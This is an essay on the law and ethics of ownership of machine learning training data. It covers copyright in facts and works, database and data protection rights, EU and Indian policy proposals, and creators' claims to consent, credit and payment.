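# Who Owns Machine Learning Training Data? Law, Ethics and Technical Evidence

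## What it would mean to own training data

Training data are the examples engineers use to fit a machine learning model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. An image generator needs pictures with captions, a language model needs text, and a model that predicts illness needs patient records. Most of this material was made or collected by other people, or includes them, usually for a quite different purpose, and many of them now object. By May 2025, dozens of lawsuits over the use of copyrighted works in AI training were pending in the United States, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025).

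Much of the dispute comes from the scale of data collection. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a study of public and practitioner opinion, reports that most developers of large models still gather data in bulk, with little regard for the licences of the original works. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose web archive underlies much of the public training data for language models, does not filter for copyright status or personal information.

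People on every side of the dispute talk about owning data, but they mean different things by it. In the strict legal sense, hardly anyone owns data. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Germany wrote in *Arguments Against Data Ownership* (2017) that no industrialised country had a general ownership right in data. Instead, the law gives some people narrower rights against some uses of some data.

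In a hypothetical case, a photographer takes a portrait of a baker. The portrait appears in an online directory of 40,000 local businesses, with the baker's name in the caption and the bakery's opening hours below. A crawler, a program that visits and saves web pages, copies the directory page. A dataset builder then adds the portrait and its caption to a large collection of images and text, and a company trains an image generator on the collection.

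### Ownership, control, contract and personal rights

Philosophers and lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004, revised January 2026) lists four elements in the usual title to a physical thing: a liberty to use it, a right to exclusive possession, a power to license others to do what would otherwise be trespass, and a power to transfer the title. In *Property Rights*, the philosopher Lawrence Becker gives a shorter list of use, transfer and exclusion, and points out that each divides further, so several people can own the same thing in different senses.

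The baker has the whole bundle of rights in her oven. She may bake in it, keep her neighbours away from it, lend it and sell it. She can also enforce these rights against strangers who take the oven, even if they never signed a contract with her. A property right is a right to exclude, use and transfer that binds everyone, and the fact that it binds everyone matters most in arguments about data.

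Some theorists object to the bundle because they think it dissolves what is really one substantial relation between a person and a thing. Others keep it but treat exclusion as the central right, and still others, such as Larissa Katz, put more weight on the owner's power to decide what happens to the resource. The bundle is at least convenient for training data, because we can ask which of the rights each claimant holds. It also shows that excluding people from data is harder than excluding them from an oven. Identical copies of the portrait can be on ten thousand disks at once, and an owner who wanted to exclude people would have to find every copy.

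Most firms that say they own their data only control it in practice. *Ownership of Data* (Swinnen, 2020) describes how this "de facto ownership" works. A company gathers and stores data, often before anyone else does, and protects it by technical means. It then sells access under contracts in which it claims to own the data. This arrangement resembles property until someone outside the contracts gets a copy. If the directory sells access on condition that customers do not train models on its data, it can sue a customer who breaks the promise, but it has no contract with a stranger who finds the customer's copy online. A property right would be enforceable against the stranger too.

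Personal rights fail the definition instead because their holders cannot transfer them. The rights to vote and to marry bind other people, but nobody can sell them or leave them in a will, so the Stanford Encyclopedia does not count them as property. The baker's rights under European data protection law are roughly of this kind. She can consent to a company's use of her name and face and later withdraw that consent, but she cannot sell the right to demand erasure. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition calls the slogan "My data belongs to me!" misleading, since data protection law gives people control over data about them without making them owners.

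### Four things that people call data

Some disputes about ownership come from using "data" for four different things, to which the law attaches different consequences.

A bakery's opening time is a fact. *SoK*, a survey of machine learning governance by Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), explains that copyright in most countries does not protect facts.

Works are original human expression, such as the portrait. If a work passes a test of originality and no exception applies, copyright gives the right holder exclusive rights to reproduce, distribute, publicly display and adapt it. The U.S. Copyright Office uses "data" as shorthand for everything that goes into training, but warns that works are not merely data in the ordinary sense, because they embody an author's expression.

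A database is an organised collection, such as the directory as a whole. Copyright covers the selection or arrangement of its contents if that is sufficiently original, which the alphabetical order of a phone book is not. The EU and the UK also give a separate database right to whoever invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents.

Personal data, such as the baker's name and face, relate to an identifiable person. European data protection law allows their use only with consent or another legal basis, and gives the person rights including access and erasure.

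One item can belong to several of these categories. The portrait, for example, is a work, personal data and a database entry. According to the law firm Reed Smith, data outside the recognised categories of intellectual property have no owner, but confidentiality terms and other rules may still restrict their use.

Swinnen distinguishes between information, the digital code that represents it, and the physical carrier, such as a disk. The disk has an ordinary owner. On Swinnen's analysis of Dutch and Belgian law, the ones and zeros on it are a state of the disk, much as wetness is a state of a towel, so whoever owns the disk owns them too. The information has no owner. A hosting company may therefore own the magnetic pattern that encodes the baker's portrait but have no right in the picture.

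### From web page to model

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a legal analysis of the generative-AI supply chain, follows creative works as people convert them into data files, compile the files into training datasets, train models on the datasets and use the models to generate new material. Copyright gives the right holder the exclusive right to copy a work, unless an exception applies, so it matters which of these steps involve copying.

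*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audits DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and traces how its builders assembled it. The baker's portrait would move through a dataset like this as follows.

1. Crawl. The crawler saves the directory page in a web archive. This copies the text, including the caption and the opening hours, and records the web address of the portrait. CommonPool's builders started from Common Crawl archives for 2014 to 2022.

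2. Stored copy. The dataset builder extracts image addresses and captions from the archive, then downloads the images. Here the builder copies the portrait itself. CommonPool's builders downloaded 16.8 billion samples at this point. Some builders delete the images afterwards, but on the Copyright Office's analysis a developer who discards a copy has still made it.

3. Filtered dataset. Software removes unwanted or duplicate items and may blur faces. Converting files and saving subsets produces more copies. CommonPool's builders then published only a table of addresses, captions and other details, with a script that downloads the images, so each user makes a fresh set of copies. The script blurs the faces it has marked unless the user switches this off, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the face detector missed at least 100 million real faces. The baker could easily be among them.

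4. Training. The developer copies the dataset to fast storage and passes it through the model in batches, adjusting the parameters slightly each time so that the model's outputs move closer to the examples. Each batch involves a temporary copy. Whether that copy lasts long enough to count in American law depends, the Copyright Office says, on the model and on the particular hardware and software.

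5. Finished model. The developer saves the parameters and may distribute them. Whether this file contains a copy of the portrait turns on memorisation, a model's retention of training examples in a form that someone can recover, and American courts have reached varying conclusions about such claims.

6. Output. A user types a request and gets an image. If the image closely resembles the portrait, it is one more copy. This can happen with a portrait of a named person: researchers who gave an image model the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" obtained a near-duplicate of a photograph from its training data.

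Most people who commented to the Copyright Office either agreed that the copying in steps 2 and 3 involves the reproduction right or did not dispute it. They argued about whether the law excuses the copying, and about what remains in the model at step 5.

### Who could claim what

Hong and colleagues list the parties connected to a scraped image, including the person it shows, the copyright holder, the uploader, the website's host and the dataset's curator. One person may fill several of these roles. The example has four claimants and one item that nobody can claim.

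The photographer normally holds the copyright in the portrait. If he has sold the copyright, the claim belongs to the buyer, such as an agency, and he no longer has one.

The baker is the data subject, the identifiable person the data are about. She probably has no copyright in the picture because she did not take it. Her claim rests on the picture and caption identifying her, and it survives any sale between the photographer and his agency.

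The directory compiled and checked 40,000 entries, which may give it a database right in the collection in the EU or the UK. It also hosts the website and sets the terms of use, but neither the database right nor control of the website makes it the owner of the portrait.

The dataset builder is also a compiler and invests in filtering and sorting, but its claim extends only to what it contributed. CommonPool's licence permits commercial use, but it covers the table of image addresses and captions, not the images. A company relying on such a licence would still lack the photographer's permission.

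The baker chose the opening hours and the directory typed them in, but nobody owns the fact that the bakery opens at seven. This is true even if the directory has a right in its whole collection of 40,000 entries.

In practice, a claimant also has to find the right party to complain to. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a similar dataset of about five billion pairs, and asked for them to be removed. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the dataset's curators did not host any of them.

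### Having a right, deserving one and proving use

Arguments about ownership tend to confuse three questions: who has a legal right to the data, who ought to have one, and who can prove that somebody used the data.

Who has a legal right to data depends on the place and time. A directory might be protected by a database right in Lyon and have no comparable protection in Chicago. Someone who says "nobody owns data" may be describing the law correctly, but this doesn't establish whether the law is fair.

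Who ought to have a right is a moral and political question. Private property lets one person decide how a resource is used and backs that decision with public force, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as continually in need of public justification. A person who says that the baker owns her face may know that no statute says so, and may mean that the baker deserves a veto or a share of the money. The Max Planck Institute's case against data ownership also includes two claims that need separate support. The first is that no such right exists. The second is that creating one would be a mistake, because it would raise transaction costs and could strengthen firms that are already powerful.

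The word "ownership" causes confusion about proof of use, because computer scientists have their own meaning for it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues define it as associating a "principal", such as a person or company, with the data or the model. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether one image model derives from another. The developer of the original model keeps part of its training images secret, adds noise to each of them, and measures how accurately the suspect model reconstructs them. Models reconstruct their own training images with less error than other images, so unusually low errors across the secret set, compared with those of independent models, suggest that somebody stole the original. The test provides evidence of where a model came from, and its result would be the same if the developer had no right to any of the images.

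Tests for whether a dataset was used in training have the same limit, and their results are also uncertain. *idSCD* (2026), which describes one such method, advises readers to treat its results as statistical evidence, not definitive proof of use, especially in legal settings. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) proposes that anyone making a rights claim should name the affected party, the operation at issue, the protected resource, the stage of the pipeline and the institutional context. The photographer might then claim that a commercial firm copied his portrait when it downloaded the dataset. Finding the portrait's address in the published table would support part of this claim, but it would not show that the firm downloaded the image, that the finished model can reproduce it, or that the photographer had refused permission.

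Whether someone owns data and whether anyone can prove it was used for training are separate questions. A firm with complete records could prove that it trained a model on the bakery's opening hours, but nobody would have a property claim. The photographer may hold an undisputed copyright in the portrait but be unable to show that anyone used it, because companies often do not disclose what they trained on.

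## The case that nobody owns data

Nobody owns a bakery's opening hours. Many lawyers argue that existing law deliberately leaves information as such without an owner, and that lawmakers should keep it that way. They accept a photographer's copyright in a portrait, but object to a right in the information itself, which is much of what developers want from training data.

### Facts have no author

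The leading American case is about a phone book. Rural Telephone Service, a company in northwest Kansas, published a directory with about 7,700 white pages listings. Feist Publications was preparing a larger directory for eleven telephone areas and offered to pay the local company in each area for its listings. Only Rural refused. Feist took the listings it needed anyway, had staff check and expand them, and published 46,878 entries, of which 1,309 were identical to Rural's. Four of these were fictitious listings that Rural had planted to catch copiers.

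Rural could prove the copying but still lost. In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Feist. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion sets out the test of originality, which requires that the author created the work independently and that it shows at least minimal creativity. Most works pass easily. If two poets who have never heard of each other write identical poems, both poems are original. Facts fail because nobody creates them. O'Connor gives the example of census takers, who copy their population figures from the world around them.

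A collection of facts can still qualify for copyright if the compiler selects or arranges them with some creativity, but the copyright then covers only the selection and arrangement. Rural had listed everyone who applied for a telephone in alphabetical order, with their town and telephone number, and the Court found these choices too obvious to qualify.

Some lower courts had followed the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, which treated copyright as a reward for the work of collecting. In a 1922 case, one of them wrote that a man who walks through a town noting the inhabitants' names and occupations becomes the author of what he collects. Anyone who wanted to publish a rival list then had to collect the same information again. O'Connor thought copyright law existed partly to prevent such wasted effort, and wrote that it "rewards originality, not effort". She also traced the originality requirement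 to the Constitution, so Congress cannot remove it by amending the copyright statute. European copyright law has moved the same way. In *Football Dataco* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that skill and labour do not make a database original, although a separate EU database right protects investment in databases.

On this reasoning, a dataset builder may copy all 40,000 opening hours from the directory, but not the photographs. *Feist* settles only the copyright question, however. The Court acknowledged that unfair competition law might sometimes protect the results of research, and in 1918 it had ruled for the Associated Press, on grounds other than copyright, against a rival that copied its news. Opponents of data property still quote Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in that case, in which he wrote that knowledge and ideas, once their authors share them, are "free as the air to common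 use".

### Determann's argument

In *No One Owns Data* (2018), the lawyer Lothar Determann extends the point from copyright to property law as a whole. He starts by separating information from the things that carry it and the things it describes. If someone paints a warning on a road about a dangerous vehicle, the road and the vehicle have owners, but the information that the vehicle is dangerous does not.

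Determann then looks for an owner in several bodies of law, which *No one owns (car) data* (Schlimm, 2023) lists as land, movable goods, trade secrets, patents, trademarks, copyright, the EU's database rules, American state laws on misappropriation, and privacy law. He finds no property in information itself under any of them. Some American statutes on the event recorders in cars use the language of ownership, but he concludes that their drafters did not mean to create property in the information.

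Determann argues that the omission is deliberate, for two reasons. First, lawmakers grant property rights in land, goods and works to encourage people to invest in and improve them, and he thinks this purpose does not apply to data as such. Second, the same information matters to many people at once. A connected car's readings concern its driver, owner, passengers and other people on the road, and the manufacturer, insurers and the police want them too. Existing laws balance these interests, and he argues that a property right would upset that balance.

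The claim about incentives is easier to attack. A car produces sensor readings whether or not anyone can own them, but labeling 100,000 X-rays takes deliberate investment. For data of that kind, defenders of the view that nobody owns data have to show that secrecy and contracts protect the investment well enough.

Determann opposes new rights in data because of their effects on speech, science and privacy. A right to exclude people from information is also a right to stop them repeating it. If the bakery owned the facts about itself, a newspaper would need its consent to report that it had failed a hygiene inspection. Bernt Hugenholtz, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, makes the same point in legal terms in *Data Property* (2017). He reads the European Convention on Human Rights as making the free flow of information the default, so a state that wants to restrict it must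 show that the restriction is necessary. On that reading, anyone who proposes property in data carries the burden of proof. Such property would mean that researchers and investigative reporters, among others, needed permission to analyse large datasets.

Privacy is the harder part of the case, because many people who say they want to own their data really want protection. Determann thinks property rights are badly suited to providing it. Litman (2000), in *Information Privacy/Information Property*, had already argued that property rights would tend to encourage the trade in personal data. According to *Beyond data ownership*, ownership proposals also create a moral hazard, because a company that acquires data through a single act of consent has little reason to limit the harm it does with them afterwards. Under a property regime, the baker might sign away the rights to her face on an online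 form and have no grounds for complaint, whereas European data protection law lets her withdraw her consent.

### The data producer's right

The European Union considered the opposite course in 2017. In October 2016 Günther Oettinger, a European commissioner, had written in a German newspaper that data were the gold of the future, and that nobody knew whether a modern car's data belonged to its manufacturer, its owner or the maker of its sensors. Hugenholtz attributes the idea of a new right to pressure from the car industry and to a fear that American companies were taking European assets.

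The European Commission's *Building a European Data Economy* (2017) put forward a "data producer's right" as one of six policy options. It would have covered machine-generated data that were non-personal or anonymised. The holder could have used the data exclusively, sold licences, and claimed damages from anyone who used them without permission, even if the two had no contract. This would have been a full property right, and holders would not have had to invest anything or organise the data to get it.

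The right was to go to the owner or long-term user of the device. Open Future's *The argument against property rights in data* (2021) explains that manufacturers controlled the data in practice and often kept others from using them, so a right for users would weaken that control and let the data be traded. To avoid creating a monopoly over information, the Commission wanted to protect only the code, the ones and zeros in the file, and leave the content free. A rival could then have used its own sensors to measure the same traffic.

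Hugenholtz did not believe that code and content would stay separate. Digital files follow standard formats, so anyone who copies the file of a film also copies the film. Under the proposed data right, the owner of the camera could have claimed rights in a film whose copyright belonged to other people. Unless lawmakers wrote copyright's research exceptions into the new right, it would also have undercut them, including the one for text and data mining that the EU was then drafting.

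He also doubted that anyone could say what the owner owned. Machines generate data continuously, and the right might attach to an hour's readings, a minute's or a second's. Different companies may also have built, paid for and operated the machine. An article in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung (2019) makes a similar point with the example of a driver whose satnav reports a jam on the A66 motorway to Wiesbaden and suggests a detour. The satnav can do this because a company has analysed position data from a vast number of cars and phones. The writer asks who would own these data, and how anyone would find and pay all the owners.

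The Commission's own Joint Research Centre was a little more sympathetic to the proposal. It thought uncertainty about ownership might make data markets less efficient, but found no compelling economic reason to intervene. In August 2017, Hugenholtz judged in *The "Data Producer's Right"* (Wolters Kluwer) that the proposal was no longer high on the Commission's agenda. Four years later, Open Future still worried that the proposal would return in a new law, the Data Act.

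The EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023 and applicable since September 2025, grants rights to access and use data instead of exclusive rights. People who use a connected product, such as a car or a tractor, can obtain the data it generates and have it sent to a company of their choice, such as an independent garage. According to the preamble, access and use rights are preferable because the manufacturer and the user both contribute to producing the data. Under the Act, the database right also does not apply to data from such devices.

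An access right suited the original problem better than ownership would have. Manufacturers could have required buyers to transfer the producer's right in every sales contract, leaving drivers no better off. An access right gives both sides the data. The Act also requires a company holding non-personal data to have a contract with the user before using the data. This rule resembles ownership but falls short of a property right because it binds only that company.

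### Using data without using it up

Data is what economists call non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves it intact for others. A thousand developers can train models on the same list of opening hours without changing it. Two bakers cannot fill the same oven at once, so ownership is useful for settling who goes first. A standard argument for private property is the tragedy of the commons, in which too many people use a resource without bearing the cost, as when herders overgraze a shared pasture. Pistor (2020), in *Rule by Data*, points out that this argument has little force for raw data, because no amount of use will exhaust it.

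Non-rivalry alone is not enough to reject property rights in data. Readers do not use up a novel either, but copyright restricts the copying of novels because fewer people might write them if anyone could sell the copies. The case against data property must also show that people will produce data without property rights. For machine data, the evidence of this is fairly good. Hugenholtz cites the German economist Wolfgang Kerber, who saw no sign of a general shortage of incentives to produce data. Kerber thought the main danger for sellers was that a first buyer would resell the data, and that sellers could deal with this by using contracts or technical restrictions, or by selling services based on the data. Kerber (2017) concluded that a data producer's right "cannot be recommended".

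Ownership could also leave useful data unused. The legal scholar Michael Heller calls this the tragedy of the anticommons, in which so many people can veto the use of something that nobody uses it. A developer using a dataset the size of CommonPool would have to clear the rights to every fact in billions of captions.

Pistor, a law professor at Columbia, doubts that a need for consent would cause this kind of gridlock. Websites in Europe must ask visitors before tracking them with cookies, and most visitors click "agree". But the risk of gridlock looks greater for training data than for cookies, because a website can ask its visitors directly, while a dataset builder working from an old web archive has no contact with the people in it.

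### Learning as freely as reading

Some defenders of this view apply the same reasoning to training itself. Anyone may read a published history book, remember its facts, pick up its way of explaining things and write a competing history without permission. The author controls copies of the book but not what readers learn from it. In 1880 the Supreme Court observed that people publish books on science and the useful arts to spread the knowledge in them, and that this purpose would fail if using the knowledge counted as piracy.

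Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026) similarly describes training as identifying facts, ideas, general patterns and statistical relationships in existing works, and holds that copyright protects none of these. Defenders of this view argue that if people may take such things from a published work by reading it, they should not need permission to take them with a machine.

The weak point in this argument is the copying. Feist took names, towns and telephone numbers from Rural's directory, but a developer who wants the facts and patterns in a million articles first copies the articles, wording included. A person can read the same articles without copying them. Defenders answer that these copies are only a means of reaching unprotected material, and American courts weigh that argument under fair use. In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office rejected the comparison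 with human learning, pointing out that a student may not copy every book in the library to get an education and that people retain only imperfect impressions of what they read.

The argument's own terms impose two further limits. It covers only what copyright leaves free, so it does not apply where a model has memorised protected expression. Creative Commons considers memorisation generally uncommon but accepts that it happens. The freedom to read a work has also never included a right to obtain it, so the law may treat a developer who used pirated copies or got round a paywall differently from one who obtained the same works lawfully.

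### Control without ownership

Pistor agrees that the economic case for property in data is unclear, but she does not find the present situation reassuring. She argues that large technology companies have treated data like wild animals, which belong to nobody until someone catches them. The companies have gathered data from billions of people and use technical barriers to keep others out. They have lobbied for laws against hacking and for stricter trade secrecy, but not for full property rights. In her view, they did not need those rights and gained from the uncertainty about who owned what. They can repeatedly sell access to the data, or predictions made from it, without giving the data up.

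Determann's advice to companies fits this description. He warns them against asserting property in data, then suggests that they list their trade secrets, tighten the contractual restrictions on employees, customers, suppliers and website visitors, and install technical security. A company that does all this has what Swinnen calls de facto ownership. Schlimm, an executive at a vehicle-tracking company who agrees with Determann, concedes that de facto ownership is possible.

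A developer building a training set could copy the directory's 40,000 opening hours, merge them with those from a thousand other directories, correct the errors and keep the result on its own servers. Anyone would be free to collect the same facts, but few could afford to, and nobody else could see the corrected version. Leaving facts free to copy, while letting people keep secret what they make from them, favours whoever can collect the most.

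Still, Pistor thinks property would not help the baker, because one person's data are worth very little unless combined with data from millions of others, and people would sign their rights away to get services they can hardly do without. She adds that when states turn control into formal property, they usually confirm the position of whoever already has control. She would prefer a collective mechanism to individual ownership.

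Grimmelmann and Mulligan (2023) defend a different kind of property right, under which a person possesses data by controlling at least one copy, and anyone who interferes with that possession can be liable. They point out that current law may protect the computer but not the data on it, which are what the victim cares about. Non-rivalry doesn't help the photographer if an intruder wipes the only copy of his archive, because nobody can use a file that no longer exists. The proposal seems to offer him much less against a company that trains on the portrait, because he still controls his own copy.

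Defenders of the no-ownership view answer Pistor's worry by proposing duties to share data. They argue that if the problem is a few companies excluding everyone else, a new right to exclude will probably end up with the same companies. Under the non-exclusive rights Open Future proposes, device users could obtain their data, people could move their records between services, researchers could study data held by platforms, and the largest companies would have to share some of what they hold. Kerber also thinks access rights can help in particular sectors.

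This is a good answer to the problem of concentration, but a demanding one, because lawmakers must decide in each case who has to share what with whom. The Data Act does so for connected devices but not for training sets. Access rights also don't help the photographer, who already has the portrait and wants a say in who else may use it. Requiring companies to share their data more widely would reduce that say.

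## The case for creators' control over their works

Training a model on the portrait does not take it away from the photographer, so his objection needs a basis other than theft in the ordinary sense. Creators usually appeal to the effort they put in, the personal character of the work, the unfairness of others profiting from it without paying, or the threat to their income.

These reasons lead to different remedies. Consent requires a developer to ask before using a work. A veto lets a creator stop a use, and an opt-out gives the creator that power without requiring the developer to ask. Credit means naming the creator. Payment can accompany any of these or replace them.

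### Labour

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argued that a person who gathers acorns or ploughs unclaimed land comes to own the result, because he has mixed his labour with it. Locke added that enough, and as good, must remain for others. Creative works meet this condition more easily than land does, since writing a novel leaves the whole language available to everyone else.

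It is less obvious what a developer does wrong on Locke's view, since the photographer still has his picture. Locke would answer that an intruder on improved land wants "the benefit of another's pains", and a developer gets that benefit too. This reasoning supports paying creators, but it less clearly supports requiring their consent. Locke held that even a government may not take property without the owner's consent, but he counted a vote of the majority's representatives as consent to taxes. A follower of Locke might therefore accept a levy that a parliament had approved, though Locke was defending taxes that fund a government, not a licence for private firms.

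The American philosopher Robert Nozick questioned the idea that people come to own something by mixing their labour with it. He asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just loses the juice. A photographer whose portrait is one of billions of training images seems to be in much the same position. Engineers also put labour into the model, and nobody can say how much of its value comes from the photographer. *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper from India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), cites legal scholars who point out that training weights its sources in a subtle and non-linear way, which makes proportionate payment very hard to calculate.

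This objection defeats any claim to own the model, but it is much weaker against a claim to payment. A developer could tell each contributor that the model would be just as good without their work, and would nearly always be right, but without any of them there would be no model. The sensible conclusion is that creators have a claim as a group, and that any division of payment among them will be rough.

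The argument also covers too much. The directory's staff worked hard too when they checked 40,000 opening hours, but in *Feist* the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat that kind of effort as a basis for copyright.

### The work as part of its maker

Another tradition starts from the author's personality. In the *Philosophy of Right* (1820), the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel argued that people become free persons in the world partly by putting their will into external things. An author does this by expressing thoughts in a book. In his view, the buyer owns the copy and may use it fully, but the author can keep the right to reproduce it.

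Civil law countries such as France protect this bond through moral rights, which are separate from the author's economic rights. A French author can decide when to disclose a work, require her name on it, object to its distortion and, after compensating the publisher, withdraw it. She cannot sell these rights. If the photographer has sold his copyright to an agency, he can no longer charge for the portrait, but he can still insist on his name beside it.

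Moral rights, however, are a poor fit for training. The photographer used up his right of disclosure when he let the directory publish the portrait. Adjusting a model's parameters does not alter the picture, so it is hard to call it distortion. The right of withdrawal comes closest to a veto, but an author exercises it against a publisher with whom they have a contract.

Credit is the natural remedy here, and in some fields it matters more than money. Researchers earn little or nothing from their articles and build careers on citations. Kochetkov (2025), in *Who Owns the Knowledge?*, argues that AI systems widely fail to attribute their sources, and that open licences such as those from Creative Commons do not adequately address training. But it is unclear what form credit should take. If a developer published a list of every contributor, a photographer would be one name among millions.

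Kochetkov also wants authors to be able to refuse to let their works be used for training, even where fair use would allow it. The personality argument is the best support for such a veto, because someone who thinks of a poem as part of herself may not want it used to train a machine she despises, however much she is paid. The argument is weaker for less personal works that copyright also protects, such as a catalogue photograph of a kettle.

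### Free riding

In 1918, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Associated Press against a rival agency that it said was trying to "reap where it has not sown". Many creators make the same complaint about AI companies. Philosophers such as H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls state the underlying principle more carefully, arguing that people who accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme owe a fair share of its burdens.

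Benefiting from other people's work does not by itself create a debt. A café next to a theatre fills up before every performance and owes the theatre nothing. Photographers also learn their trade by looking at other people's pictures, mostly without paying for them, so a developer can ask why training software on pictures should require payment.

Part of the answer is that the photographer gave something back by making pictures from which others could learn. A developer that sells access to a model uses other people's work on a far larger scale and may compete with the people who made it. Still, this is a difference of degree. A researcher who trains a small model and gives it away is closer to the young photographer than to a large company, so the fairness argument has little force against her. The argument supports payment in proportion to commercial gain but not a veto, because a company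 that has paid its share is no longer free-riding.

### Harm to a livelihood

Copyright has long been meant to protect incomes. Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710 was a response to unauthorised printing that had too often led to the ruin of authors "and their families", according to the foreword to De la Vega's *Copyright and AI training* (2026). DPIIT's committee applied this reasoning to AI, arguing that people will have less reason to create new work if models trained on their existing work undercut its sales. Indian news broadcasters told the committee that AI summaries compete directly with news reports, which earn money for only a short time.

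The evidence of harm comes mostly from creators' own reports. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes a survey of hundreds of people in British fiction publishing. In it, 39% of novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income, for example through the loss of other work that supports their writing. Some 85% expected it to reduce their income in future, and 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) found less damage at the end of 2024, when only 7% of authors and illustrators were certain they had lost job opportunities to AI and another 18% thought it possible.

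Critics of the Indian paper point out that falling incomes do not necessarily mean fewer books. Scaria, a law professor in Bengaluru, objects that the committee offered no empirical evidence, from any sector or country, that generative AI leads to underproduction.

A bigger problem for creators is that they can lose work to a model whether or not it was trained on their writing or art. A ghostwriter could still lose jobs to a model trained only on licensed novels and books out of copyright. If a thousand novelists agree to license their work, the novelist who refuses faces the same competitor, so her veto does not protect her from replacement unless nearly everyone else refuses too. The livelihood argument supports a veto less well than it supports a fund for people who lose income, including those whose work no developer ever copied.

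### What creators say they want

Liang and colleagues surveyed 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors in November and December 2024. About 91% thought it unfair to train AI on writers' and illustrators' works without compensation, and 79% would refuse to allow training on their existing works even if they were paid. Of those who would allow it, 76% expected payment, and half of this group wanted at least $1,000 per work. That leaves about 33 of the 419 who expected payment but would have accepted less than $1,000 per work. The society encouraged its members to take part, and authors with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer.

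British writers seem more open to licensing their work. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that writers surveyed by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society did not necessarily oppose training, provided they gave permission (91%), received fair compensation (96%) and got credit (87%). About 81% would welcome collective licensing, and 72% wanted to keep a right to opt out. The society collects money for writers, which may have influenced its questions and its respondents. In the Cambridge survey, according to The Independent, 86% wanted developers to obtain an opt-in, but only 48% favoured collective licensing by an industry body.

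The Australian and British results may be compatible, since a novelist can hope that nobody trains on her books and still want someone to collect the money if they do. The surveys in both countries suggest that most authors want to be asked for permission and paid.

The British government's consultation on the question received over 11,500 responses. Kochetkov reports that 88% backed requiring licences in all cases, while 3% backed the opt-out the government preferred. He compares the result to a public mandate. The comparison seems too strong, because people choose whether to respond to a consultation, and those with something to lose are the most likely to do so.

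### Three remedies for one photographer

Under a prior consent rule, the developer would have to ask the photographer, who could name a price or refuse. All the content-industry representatives DPIIT's committee consulted wanted this kind of voluntary licensing. The committee thought it impractical because online content may belong to a billion copyright owners. It also worried that firms that had already collected their data would gain an advantage over newcomers. The photographer would also have little bargaining power. Sy Damle, a former U.S. Copyright Office official, told Congress that so much training data is available that no individual could demand more than a nominal sum.

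The request may come from an intermediary. One Australian publisher asked its authors to let it include their books in a broad agreement with an AI company. The novelist Laura Jean McKay compared such a request to "being asked to sign our own death warrant".

**Opt-out.** Developers could train on the portrait unless the photographer objected in time, and he would first have to learn that he could object. The portrait is on the directory's website, so the directory controls the robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers should avoid. If someone copies the picture elsewhere and strips out its metadata, his objection is lost. He also could not tell whether developers had respected his objection unless they disclosed their training data in detail, which they resist because it burdens them and may expose trade secrets. *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution,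 an Indian think tank, still recommends an opt-out for publicly accessible data, with commercial licences for proprietary datasets.

**Collective licensing.** The photographer would join a society that negotiates with developers for all its members and divides the proceeds among them. Under extended collective licensing, the deal also covers photographers who never joined, unless they opt out, and the society sets money aside for those it cannot find. The photographer gains bargaining power and keeps his veto. The U.S. Copyright Office has suggested extended licensing as a fallback for AI training, and prefers collective licensing to compulsory licences, whose rates are difficult to undo. DPIIT's committee feared that societies would use their power to demand excessive royalties that large companies could pay but start-ups could not.

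### India's mandatory licence

The Indian committee itself proposes a statutory levy. Developers could train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access, and right holders could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a percentage of their revenue to a central non-profit body. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, which courts could review. According to the European Commission's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), the percentage would apply to global gross revenue, and only once the developer had commercialised its system.

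The photographer would have to register the portrait to receive a share. A society for his class of work would then pass on his share, even if he was not a member. India has four registered copyright societies, for sound recordings, films, musical works and dramatic works, so photographers would first need one of their own.

His share would probably be small. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and the rate is 1%, creating a pool of $100 million. If a billion owners each registered one work and split the pool equally, each would receive ten cents. If owners registered only a million works, each work would earn $100 a year. Collecting societies would need a better rule than equal division. Radio stations can count how often they play a song, but a trained model contains no comparable record. Scaria expects the money to go mainly to large right holders such as music labels and major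 publishers.

A study for the European Parliament proposes a variation that leaves creators more control. Developers would owe remuneration that authors could not waive, even at a publisher's request, and right holders could also opt out with a machine-readable signal. EU law already treats payment and refusal as separate in the neighbouring field of press publishing. According to De la Vega, the EU's Court of Justice held in May 2026 that member states may not replace press publishers' right to prohibit online uses of their publications with a right to compensation.

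Nasscom, which represents the technology industry, dissented from the Indian plan within the committee and asked for an exception with an opt-out. IPRMENTLAW's *A Doctrinal Critique of the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI* argues that the committee created remedies before establishing that training infringes copyright. The proposal has not become law. The committee's second paper, on AI outputs, was due by February 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that it was not yet ready.

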